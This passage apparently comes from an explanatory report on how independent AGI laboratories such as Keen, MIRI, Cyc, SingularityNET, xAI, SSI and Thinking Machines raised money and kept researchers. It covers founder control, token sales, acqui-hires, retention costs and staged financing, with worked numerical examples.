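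In January 2025 Numenta moved the research into a nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, which publishes its software for anyone to use. The neuroscientist Viviane Clay became executive director, with a staff of seven. According to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*, Hawkins sits on the boards of both organisations. After twenty years, the founder still has influence over the project, but its team is small and its software is still far from general intelligence.

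Marek Rosa, a Slovak game developer, founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014 with $10 million of his own, earned mostly from the game *Space Engineers*. GoodAI set out to build general AI by teaching systems skills step by step, and later worked on networks of small learning agents. It employed a few dozen people at most. By the mid-2020s, much of its work had moved to drones and to AI characters for a game. Rosa could make that change without anyone's approval, and no investor could hold GoodAI to its original aim.

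### A small round from chosen investors

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, raised $20 million for Keen Technologies in August 2022. According to Slashdot's *John Carmack's AGI Startup Keen Raises $20M*, the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross led the round, alongside the venture firm Sequoia and several technology founders. Carmack did not disclose the valuation, and the voting terms are not public.

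Carmack said he could have funded the research himself but wanted other people's money to make him more disciplined, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*. He could therefore turn down investors whose terms he disliked. One investor called the deal a "total moonshot", which suggests that the backers expected a small chance of an enormous gain and would not press for early revenue.

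Keen worked from Carmack's house at first, with one engineer and his brother as finance chief. Its $20 million round could support a team of eight for nearly six years if each person cost $300,000 a year and computing cost $1 million a year. It would not pay for one training run on the scale of those at the leading laboratories.

Carmack's plan assumes that the field lacks ideas. When Richard Sutton joined Keen in 2023, Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the field was "awash in capital, compute, and data" but dominated by fashion. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Keen's work since then includes a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. In Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a recorded talk, Carmack argues that simulations that wait for the program to finish computing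 have made researchers too comfortable.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen to start his own laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes its goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. His departure was a serious loss for a team as small as Keen's, and keeping control of the company did not prevent it.

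### Donations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build an AI that would improve itself. Within a few years, Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would probably be disastrous unless researchers first learned how to make its goals safe. The institute turned to that problem and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

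MIRI is a nonprofit, and its donors got no votes. It relied on modest gifts for years before receiving larger ones, including $7.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor in 2021. The anonymous donor, though, limited how much of the gift MIRI could spend each year before 2025.

Donations let MIRI abandon its original product, which few investors would have allowed. In 2020 it announced that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. It has since shifted mostly to public communication and policy, and now argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Lack of money limited MIRI's staff, but it had stopped trying to build AGI long before its largest gifts arrived.

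### A consortium, then contracts

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. He believed that AI systems failed because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to write it down, fact by fact, in formal logic. Once Cyc had enough facts, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading. The project belonged to MCC, a research consortium in Texas that American technology companies had set up in response to a Japanese computing programme.

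Cycorp, which later took over the project, puts spending in the project's first decade at $100 million. By 1993 several of the member companies were complaining about overhead charges of 300%, and MCC decided to end the project. Cycorp began as an independent company at the end of 1994, with Lenat as chief executive. He held the post for most of the next three decades and died in 2023.

Military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of Cycorp's funding before 2010. Commercial work later replaced that funding. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes efforts to sell Cyc through another company, Lucid, which is unrelated to the Lisp firm of the same name. One project helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies.

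Contracts kept Cycorp stable and left Lenat in charge, but his control reportedly made it hard to recruit an outside chief executive or experienced sales staff. Liu reports in *Cyc* that the project spent $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years to build 30 million rules, and concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence. That averages 50 people and $5 million a year.

### Selling tokens

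In a token sale, a venture creates digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and sells some of them to the public. Buyers usually get the right to spend the tokens on a service that may not exist yet, and can trade them in the meantime. They normally get no shares in the company and no claim on its profits, so the founders raise money without diluting their ownership. OpenAI's leaders considered a token sale in early 2018 and rejected it.

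Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, raised money for SingularityNET through a token sale in December 2017. SingularityNET was an online marketplace where AI programs could buy services from one another, and it was also meant to support his work on AGI. The sale raised $36 million in about a minute.

A venture that keeps some of its tokens has a budget tied to their price. Suppose it creates a billion tokens, sells half at 8 cents each for $40 million, and keeps the rest. If the price rises to 50 cents, its reserve is worth $250 million on paper. If the price then falls to 1 cent, it is worth $5 million, and selling much of it would push the price down further. The founders have no investor on the board, but thousands of traders may react to every announcement. US regulators can also treat a token as a security if buyers expect to profit from the seller's efforts,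 which restricts how the venture may sell it.

In 2024, SingularityNET's token holders voted to merge their token with those of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. The vote gave them some control over the venture's finances even though they owned no shares. Ocean left the alliance in October 2025, and by the end of that year the joint token had lost more than 90% of its peak value. Goertzel still led SingularityNET and its AGI research. The project had released early versions of its software, Hyperon, which combines logical reasoning with neural networks, but nothing that rivaled the leading AI models.

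### Founder wealth on the largest scale

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. His fortune and reputation helped it raise far more outside money than any other independent project. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. SpaceX and Tesla, which he also ran, each agreed to invest $2 billion. Within about two years, xAI had built one of the world's largest AI computing centres, and its models matched those of older laboratories on several tests.

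xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. It gave up this status in 2024 without announcing the change. In March 2025 it merged with Musk's social network, X, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired the combined company for shares, in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. xAI's investors became shareholders in a rocket and satellite company that Musk also controlled.

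Musk kept control throughout, but the legal commitment lasted about a year. His position was close to that of the founder in the earlier example, who held 60% of the votes and made a promise nobody else could enforce. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026.

| Effort | Main source of money | Known sum | Who kept control | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta | Founder and private backers | No reliable total | Founders | Brain research moved to a nonprofit in 2025 |
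| GoodAI | Founder | $10 million at the start | Marek Rosa | Mostly drones and game characters |
| Keen | Small private round | $20 million | Terms not public; Carmack leads | Active, but Sutton left in July 2026 |
| MIRI | Donations | Largest gift $15.6 million | Nonprofit board | Campaigns for a halt to superhuman AI |
| Cyc | Consortium, then contracts | About $200 million | Douglas Lenat, from 1994 | Commercial software |
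| SingularityNET | Token sale | $36 million | Ben Goertzel, with some token holder votes | Research continues; token far below its peak |
| xAI | Founder's wealth and large investors | Over $30 billion | Elon Musk | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |

### Did independence starve these projects?

Apart from xAI, none of these efforts came near AGI, and none had much money by the standards of today's leading laboratories. Discovery Loop's first round was six times what Cyc spent in 40 years. The founders may have failed because keeping control limited how much capital they could raise, which would fit Wasserman's advice that control-minded founders should choose businesses that need little capital. Alternatively, their technical ideas may have been wrong, in which case more money would have led to larger failures.

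Cyc is the clearest case for the rival explanation. Fifty people worked on it for 40 years, which is a substantial trial of one idea. Lenat completed most of the work he had planned, but the learning that was supposed to follow never happened. Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other software companies also offered, so its common-sense knowledge did not seem to give it an advantage even in narrow tasks. A larger budget would have paid for more rules, but there is little sign that a shortage of rules was the problem.

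Neural networks show that the first convincing evidence for a good idea can be cheap to produce. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest with a network they had trained on two consumer graphics cards. Turning that result into today's systems took billions of dollars, but Numenta, GoodAI and SingularityNET all had enough money for an experiment the size of the Toronto one. Their failure to produce a comparable result counts against their approaches, though less strongly than Cyc's record does.

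A weakness of this argument is that a shortage of compute can look like a technical failure. Neural networks often gave disappointing results in the decades before 2012, partly because computers were too slow, and someone judging the field in 1995 might have concluded that the approach didn't work. Numenta's or Keen's ideas could be in the same position now, and Keen has had only a few years to develop its ideas.

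The way founders choose their funding makes the comparison even harder. Founders with unfashionable theories have trouble finding investors and are more likely to pay for the work themselves, so unusual ideas and small budgets tend to occur together, even if neither causes the other. xAI used methods that other laboratories had already shown to work, so its quick progress is better evidence of what money can do for a known method than of what it would have done for Cyc.

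Independence probably did the most harm at Cyc by letting the project continue. The consortium's members could end their support, and did after ten years. Once Lenat controlled the company, nobody could insist on a change of method. Such independence could one day save a correct idea that investors would have dropped, but Cyc's idea has not turned out to be correct.

A founder can partly distinguish between the two explanations with small experiments. Suppose a system makes errors on 40% of a test, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the errors by a fifth, to 32% and then 25.6%. Then money is plausibly the constraint, and the founder has results to show investors. If the error rates are instead 40%, 39% and 39%, a large round would be a poor use of money.

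### Signs that a project is stalling

A finish date that keeps moving is one of the earliest warnings. In 1984, Lenat's team expected to need ten years to prepare Cyc to learn by itself. In 1989, they thought they needed another five. In 1999, a former leader of the project estimated that a consumer product was about ten years away. One missed date means little in research, but the estimated wait was longer in 1999 than in 1989.

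Paid work can also displace the research. Contracts are useful if they test the main idea, as a hospital search tool might have tested Cyc's common sense, but they are a distraction if ordinary software would satisfy the customer equally well. A project that earns $2.4 million of its $3 million budget from such distracting work may look healthy, though only a fifth of its money is free for research.

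Cyc's lack of outside tests is another warning. It never appeared on public benchmarks, and academics found it difficult to use, so almost no one but its staff could judge its progress. A founder without investors to satisfy has less reason to arrange outside tests, despite needing them more.

People's reasons for leaving are also informative. Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 to build databases for a different programming language, after seeing that the company was not reacting to its decline. His move was a judgement on the market for Lisp as well as on the company's management. Sutton left Keen to pursue goals that sound close to Keen's own, which suggests he had less doubt about the ideas than about whether Keen was the best place to work on them. Unlike outsiders, who can only guess at such motives, a founder can ask people why they are leaving.

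A shortage of cash is the last sign to appear, and ignoring it does the most harm. A project that spends $4 million a year and has $6 million left will run out in 18 months. If it takes six months to raise a round and another year to produce a result worth showing, the founder has to start the experiment now. LMI waited until it needed capital, and the terms it accepted helped create a competitor.

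## Using scarce researchers as bargaining power

By the time LMI sold shares to Texas Instruments in 1983, most of the engineers who knew its machine best worked for Symbolics. A laboratory that still employs the people a funder wants can ask for more money or fewer conditions. This works only if the researchers will accept less than a rival would pay, and if investors believe the researchers will stay.

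### Recruiting with a purpose

Scientists do seem to give up pay for work they value. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists choosing jobs. Many had several offers, so Stern could compare offers made to the same person, much as Hsu did with startups. In the working paper, companies that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average than companies that did not. A similar pattern remained when Stern excluded university offers.

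The pay discount for the right to publish is visible only when comparing offers made to the same person. Suppose a strong candidate can earn $120,000 without the right to publish or $90,000 with it, and a weaker candidate can earn $80,000 without it or $60,000 with it. If the strong candidate chooses to publish and the weaker one chooses the higher salary, a survey of accepted jobs would show publishing scientists earning $10,000 more.

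OpenAI recruited its first team with a similar appeal, in a far more expensive field. Before it opened as a nonprofit in December 2015, Greg Brockman, its first chief technology officer, asked the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio who the best researchers were. Brockman invited ten of them to a winery in Napa Valley, and nine joined. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, said in 2016 that other companies had offered him two to three times what he thought he was worth. The size of the offers put him off because he suspected they were partly meant to stop OpenAI from getting started.

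The recruits still earned a lot. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to lead OpenAI's research, made about $1.9 million in 2016, according to OpenAI's tax filing. On the day of the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chair with Elon Musk, heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. He asked Musk to agree to raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone.

OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails during a legal dispute with Musk. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. He was asking for a major expansion at the time, so he had a reason to describe the problem as one that money would solve. But one would also expect a mission-driven laboratory to lose people over pay as it grows, because the people who care most about the mission join first.

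Suppose twenty researchers could each earn $1 million a year elsewhere. Five would join for $400,000, another five for $700,000, and the other ten only for the full million. If everyone on a team gets the same salary, a team of five costs $2 million a year, a team of ten costs $7 million, and a team of twenty costs $20 million, which is ten times the money for four times as many people as the team of five. Brockman wanted to grow OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

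Stern's 25% discount also helps show how well a mission can compete with a richer rival's pay. A researcher willing to accept a quarter less might turn down $1 million for a $750,000 job, but that willingness would not be enough to keep them there if someone else offered $5 million.

### What recruits ask for in return

Letting researchers publish costs a laboratory little money, but it gives rivals the results. In its launch announcement, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish. By January 2018, Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI did not encourage paper writing.

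Equity was harder for OpenAI to offer, since a nonprofit has no shares. The founders planned to supplement salaries with stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran. Musk objected in November 2015 that this would muddle people's incentives. A company can grant its own shares, but every grant dilutes the stakes of its founders and investors.

Some researchers also want a say in how the laboratory uses their work. In 2015 Altman proposed a bylaw that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to it. Staff could cite such a clause in a dispute, but the board would still decide whether to release the technology.

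Staff have more influence when they act together. After talks about a new structure failed in 2017, Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with a starting budget of $1 billion. OpenAI writes that its team did not want to work at Tesla. Without the team, Tesla would have gained little from the deal. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, and he returned within days.

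### Raising money on a reputation

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. They said the company would aim to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products first. That September, when SSI had ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, or about $500 million per employee, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

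In the spring of 2025, SSI reportedly raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, though it had published no results since raising its first $1 billion. Investors received about a fifth of the company for the first $1 billion and about a sixteenth for the next $2 billion.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes to the other directors' four.

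The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each. If the team owns a fraction *f* of the company and everyone else has ordinary shares, its part of the vote is

100*f* / (100*f* + 1 − *f*),

which is more than half whenever *f* is above 1/101, or just under 1%. A team that started with 60% could sell a fifth of the company eighteen times and still have a majority.

In Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025), the venture investor Nnamdi Okike objected to the board terms. He argued that if one founder wins every vote, the other directors have no real part in decisions such as whether to sell the company. He expected few investors to accept such terms, but Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, led the round.

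Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. The company builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who had run a medical AI company, is chief executive. LeBrun warned that AMI would not have a product in three months or revenue in six.

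Flapping Airplanes, the laboratory that reached a $6 billion valuation in 2026, wants to train models on far less data. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, reports that what is evidently the same company raised its $1 billion within nine months. The table compares the four laboratories, with an asterisk marking terms known only from press reports.

| Laboratory | Early funding | Valuation | Founders' votes | Product promised at the start | Latest known state |
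|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $1 billion, September 2024 | $5 billion* | Not public | Nothing before safe superintelligence | Nothing on sale by August 2026; Nvidia has invested |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion | Murati can outvote the board*; team has 100 votes a share* | AI systems that people can adapt | Two releases; preparing a round at about $40 billion* |
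| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $3.5 billion before the money | Not public | Research first, uses in industry and health later | At the research stage in March 2026 |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion, by October 2026* | $6 billion* | Not public | New training methods | No product |

These founders sold roughly the usual share of their companies. SSI's investors got 20% if its $5 billion valuation included the new money. Thinking Machines sold 17%, AMI 23% and Flapping Airplanes about 14 to 17%. Walker's median for a first round is 18%. The founders' reputations brought them several hundred times as much money as an ordinary startup gets for that share. SSI also avoided promising an early product, and Murati got voting control of Thinking Machines.

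A reputation for running products may be worth less. *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Kevin Weil was seeking at least $750 million for an AI science startup. But he may simply have needed less money.

By mid-2026, investors in the two older laboratories could judge more than the researchers' reputations. In July, Nvidia invested what SSI called a "substantial" sum in the company after seeing some of its secret research. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites press reports of $5 billion. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI said the deal would increase its compute tenfold within a year because its research had become "worth scaling". In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near.

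Thinking Machines released Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models, in October 2025 and its own first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Anyone can use Inkling's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*).

### Large companies that hire the team

In 2024, three large technology companies each hired a laboratory's founders and many of its researchers without buying the laboratory. Each also paid the laboratory for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The sums in the table come from press reports.

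| Laboratory | Hired by | Who moved | What investors got | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | A company selling AI to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | The chief executive and about two-thirds of staff | Roughly their money back | A small company with a narrower plan |
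| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | About 2.5 times their money | A chatbot company owned by its staff |

Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, including some $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so the payment alone could not have repaid its investors in full. The rest would have had to come from unspent cash or the value of the remaining business. Britain's competition authority decided the hiring counted as a merger but approved it.

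Character.AI's staff did better than most. Google paid about $2.7 billion, and staff who stayed got cash for their vested shares. When Google hired the chief executive and some researchers from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, in a $2.4 billion deal in July 2025, many of the employees left behind reportedly stood to get nothing. A few days later, another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf and gave all the remaining employees a payout.

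Investors have less protection in these deals than in an ordinary sale. Under the NVCA's model documents, an exclusive licence of nearly all a company's technology counts as a sale, so the liquidation preference applies, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not. With a non-exclusive licence, investors' payout depends on how much the large company will pay for a quick and friendly transfer.

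Meta spent more than anyone on AI researchers in 2025. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Scale's investors received most of that money in cash and kept their remaining shares. Employees also received money for their vested shares, but a month later Scale laid off about 200 people.

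Meta also tried to buy SSI. When Sutskever refused, Meta hired his cofounder, Gross. Thinking Machines turned down Meta too, rejecting an offer that The Next Web (2026) puts at roughly $1 billion, about a twelfth of the startup's July 2025 valuation. Meta then made large individual offers to several of the startup's researchers that summer, according to Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*.

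At first they stayed, but cofounder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in the autumn. In January 2026 OpenAI hired two more cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Murati told staff she had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct. OpenAI said it did not share her concerns and had been planning the hires for weeks, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

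By May, 13 of the 42 founding team members had left. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that investors in SSI or Thinking Machines were paid for these departures. A large company pays a licence fee to move a whole team at once with its leaders' help, but if it can hire the researchers one at a time, it only has to pay the researchers.

### Why votes do not hold a team together

Murati had about as much formal control as a founder can get. She used it to refuse to sell the company to Meta, but it gave her no power to stop Tulloch from resigning.

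Departures can also lead to more departures. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers, each with a stake that will be worth $100 million if the laboratory succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each researcher who stays adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success. With all ten, the chance is 30% and a stake is worth $30 million on average. A rival offers each researcher $20 million in cash.

| Researchers who stay | Chance of success | Average value of a stake | Better to take $20 million? |
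|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | $30 million | No |
| 8 | 24% | $24 million | No |
| 7 | 21% | $21 million | No |
| 6 | 18% | $18 million | Yes |

The laboratory can lose three people for unrelated reasons, but if a fourth leaves, the other six would all be better off leaving too. If the rival raises its offer to $28 million, one departure is enough to trigger this, because the remaining nine researchers would have stakes worth only $27 million each. The founder's votes don't affect this calculation. A real team might break up sooner, because most people prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average.

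Researchers have used the same freedom to start laboratories. Murati took about 20 colleagues with her from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. LeCun left Meta after a reorganisation put Wang above him. Meta also lost some of its expensive new recruits within weeks, so even the highest bidder could not count on keeping people.

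Musk made a related argument while negotiating for control of OpenAI in 2017, telling Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company really on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual. By then, more of OpenAI's progress depended on computing power. Sutskever had written in early 2016 that large computing clusters mattered less than top people, but in June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

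The later departures give some support to Brockman and Sutskever. Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of compute may have been one reason researchers left the newer laboratories for older ones. A researcher who leaves a laboratory with a huge computer has to find another such computer elsewhere. Researchers therefore probably have the most bargaining power before the laboratory has built much, which is also when founders are negotiating the first terms.

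Thinking Machines could also still seek a high valuation after losing people. In late 2025 it was discussing a $50 billion valuation. After the departures and the release of Inkling, it was in talks at $40 billion or more before the new money, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation would give new investors 11.1% of the company, compared with 9.1% at $50 billion.

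The departures may not explain the difference, since nobody had agreed to the higher figure. And $40 billion is still more than three times the July 2025 valuation. RB.RU's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (2026) described the round as still in preparation in November. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that about half of the money might come from Nvidia. That could give a supplier influence over the company, even though its founder cannot be outvoted.

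### Signs that a team may break up

A founder can first check how many people the valuation depends on by asking investors which departures would make them withdraw. If they name three people, a rival could drive them away by hiring just those three. One former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had hired from Thinking Machines partly to damage that company's fundraising.

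Vesting dates are easy to predict. Shares in US startups usually vest over four years, with a quarter vesting at the end of the first year and none before then. Many of the departures from Thinking Machines came around the time its early employees reached the one-year mark. A founder who waits until then to discuss pay will probably be competing with an offer the researcher already has.

Complaints about a company's direction are another sign that researchers may leave. Some Thinking Machines staff were frustrated that they did not know what the product would be, though the company had reportedly addressed this by January 2026. Researchers who cannot get enough computing time may also look elsewhere. Both problems cost less to fix before a rival makes an offer.

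It is also a bad sign if investors are the last to know. Several backers of Thinking Machines told Palazzolo that the January departures caught them completely off guard. A director who can always be outvoted has less reason to ask awkward questions and may be told less.

Some researchers leave for reasons other than dissatisfaction with the company. Lilian Weng, at least the fourth of Thinking Machines' six cofounders to leave, returned to OpenAI in July 2026 after months of serious illness, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026). Such departures are hard to prevent, so a laboratory that would collapse after one or two of them is fragile even if everyone there is happy.

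### What it costs to keep people

Vesting is the usual remedy, but a rich rival can pay for what a researcher forfeits. Someone who left after 15 months with a $20 million stake vesting over four years would keep $6.25 million and lose $13.75 million. With six-year vesting, the loss would be $15.8 million, so the longer schedule adds only about $2 million to the rival's bill. It also makes recruiting harder, since Google and Meta have offered researchers stock that vests unusually fast.

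Retention grants, which pay people extra to stay, can be in cash or shares. Giving 20 researchers $10 million each in cash costs $200 million, a tenth of what Thinking Machines raised in 2025, and leaves less money for compute. Granting the same amount in new shares would dilute the owners of a $12 billion company by only 1.6%, but it would do less to keep someone who is leaving because the shares are risky.

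A laboratory can reduce that risk by letting staff sell some of their shares to outside investors. But people who have made a fortune may feel freer to leave, and other shareholders may want to sell too. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025) reports that Menlo Ventures tells founders it will join such a sale if the founder is selling and its own stake has grown tenfold. If buyers want only $50 million of shares, anything Menlo sells reduces the amount the founder and staff can sell.

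Investors can also make part of their money depend on named researchers staying. This protects the investors, but it lets a rival know exactly whom to hire. If $500 million of a round depends on five people, each of them can threaten to block it by leaving, and so may have an effective veto even when the founder has kept all the votes.

Non-competes do little to stop researchers leaving for rivals in California, though in Britain DeepMind's employment contracts can delay such a move. A laboratory can still ask a strategic investor not to recruit its staff for a year or two, preferably before the investor sees the research. This promise needs careful limits because competition law can forbid companies from agreeing not to hire each other's workers.

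Sharing authority is a bigger concession for the founder than offering money, but it addresses complaints that money does not. Researchers could elect a director, control part of the computing budget, or have the right to approve changes to the research plan. They could then delay or reject decisions that the founder thinks are right. Murati's reported terms gave her team powerful shares but let her outvote the whole board alone. A team with a real say in the product might have had fewer reasons to leave, but that probably would not have been enough to counter the largest offers.

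Researchers' extra votes should expire when they leave the laboratory. Otherwise, a researcher who leaves with vested shares carrying 100 votes each could work for a competitor and still help decide the laboratory's future. The charter can prevent this by converting those shares into ordinary ones on the day the holder leaves. Recruits may ask for more compensation in return, because they would lose their say in the mission if the founder dismissed them.

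## Using research results to raise money on better terms

A strong research result gives funders something to judge besides the team's CVs, which matters because researchers can leave. A venture that expects a good result soon may therefore do better to raise a little money first and the rest after the result, at a higher valuation.

### Staged financing

Staged financing lets investors decide at each milestone whether to continue. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* describes the traditional explanation, that investors want to be able to abandon a bad project, and argues that staging also gives both sides a reason to put in effort.

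The ability to stop funding matters because founders often want to continue a failing project and know more about it than their investors do. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. It found that investors checked on companies more often in industries with few physical assets, high research spending and market values well above the book value of their assets. Such a gap suggests that most of a company's worth lies in future growth. Investors can sell a failed company's factory, but they recover little from abandoned research.

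By these measures, an AGI laboratory that rents its computers should get its money in small instalments. Most of the laboratories on Etzioni's list got one large sum instead. Gompers compared industries, so the results do not show which schedule would have been better for any particular company.

### What a good result is worth

Suppose the founders own all of a venture that has a pre-money valuation of $80 million and needs $100 million. If they raise the full amount now, they keep 80/180 = 44.4%.

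Instead of raising $100 million at once, founders could raise $20 million for a decisive experiment and $80 million later. At a pre-money valuation of $80 million, the first round leaves them with 80%. If the experiment works and the pre-money valuation rises to $400 million, the second round multiplies their stake by 400/480, leaving them with 66.7%. If it fails and the valuation is still $80 million, the second round multiplies their stake by 80/160, leaving them with 40%.

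| Plan | Experiment | Founders' percentage | Value of their stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $100 million now | Works | 44.4% | $213 million |
| Raise $100 million now | Fails | 44.4% | $71 million |
| Raise $20 million, then $80 million | Works | 66.7% | $320 million |
| Raise $20 million, then $80 million | Fails | 40% | $64 million |

If the chance of success is 60%, staging leaves the founders with an average of 0.6 × 66.7 + 0.4 × 40 = 56% of the company. Their average stake is larger than if they raised everything at once, as long as the chance of success is above one in six. With one vote per share, staging also gives them a 60% chance of keeping their majority, which they would lose immediately in a single large round.

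Measured in money, the threshold is only one in sixteen, because the founders gain their extra percentage points when the company is worth most. The opening price implies the same chance of success. After the single large round, the company would be worth $480 million if the experiment worked and $160 million if it failed, so its expected value at that chance is $180 million (480/16 + 160 × 15/16). Staging therefore pays when the founders are more confident than their investors and have good reason to be. Real investors also want compensation for risk and delay, so a low price does not always mean that they doubt the experiment.

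The founders gain only if they can renegotiate the share price. Investors sometimes promise the later money in the first contract, and Kaplan and Strömberg found that future financing often depended on measurable performance. If the contract sets the original price for the second batch of shares, the founders own 44.4% after a successful experiment, the same as if they had raised all the money at the start.

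### If the second round never comes

The calculation assumes that someone will invest $80 million even after a failed experiment. If nobody does, the founders own 80% of a company with no money. If we count that stake as zero, their average stake falls from 56% to 40%, and raising in stages beats the single large round only if the chance of success is above two in three. If one successful experiment in five also failed to attract money, perhaps because the funding market had weakened, the average would be 32%.

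Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimates that 40% of US startups first funded between 2005 and 2015 closed even though they were worth continuing, and that half of these would have been sold or listed on a stock market if they had had more money. Nobody can observe what a closed company would have achieved, so Parry inferred this from a model fitted to the timing and size of funding rounds. The main version of the model treats all startups as identical at the outset, so the 40% is a rough guide.

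Long projects need more rounds, so they run this risk more often. In Parry's model, investors who doubt that others will follow them put in more at the start. That could explain why AGI laboratories raise large first rounds despite Gompers's findings, although their founders' bargaining power probably matters too.

### Results from games

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, produced one of the first results to attract wide interest in AGI. In December 2013, its researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It outperformed earlier programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three. Google agreed to buy DeepMind the following month.

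The same program learned every game without anyone telling it the rules, so a funder could see it as a small example of general intelligence. People with no technical training could watch it improve. It is unclear how much the program contributed to the sale, since Google was also buying the team that built it.

OpenAI chose a harder game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for territory. It started with a simplified one-on-one version. Emails published by OpenAI show that Musk and Brockman planned the announcement around the game's annual world championship for maximum effect. On 11 August 2017, the program beat some of the world's best players. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step: "This is the triggering event." Talks about turning the nonprofit into a company followed.

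The win also showed that more computing power could produce better results. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor said that most of the work was engineering to run existing algorithms at a larger scale. Investors can see more clearly what the next round will buy when progress comes from scale rather than from a new idea.

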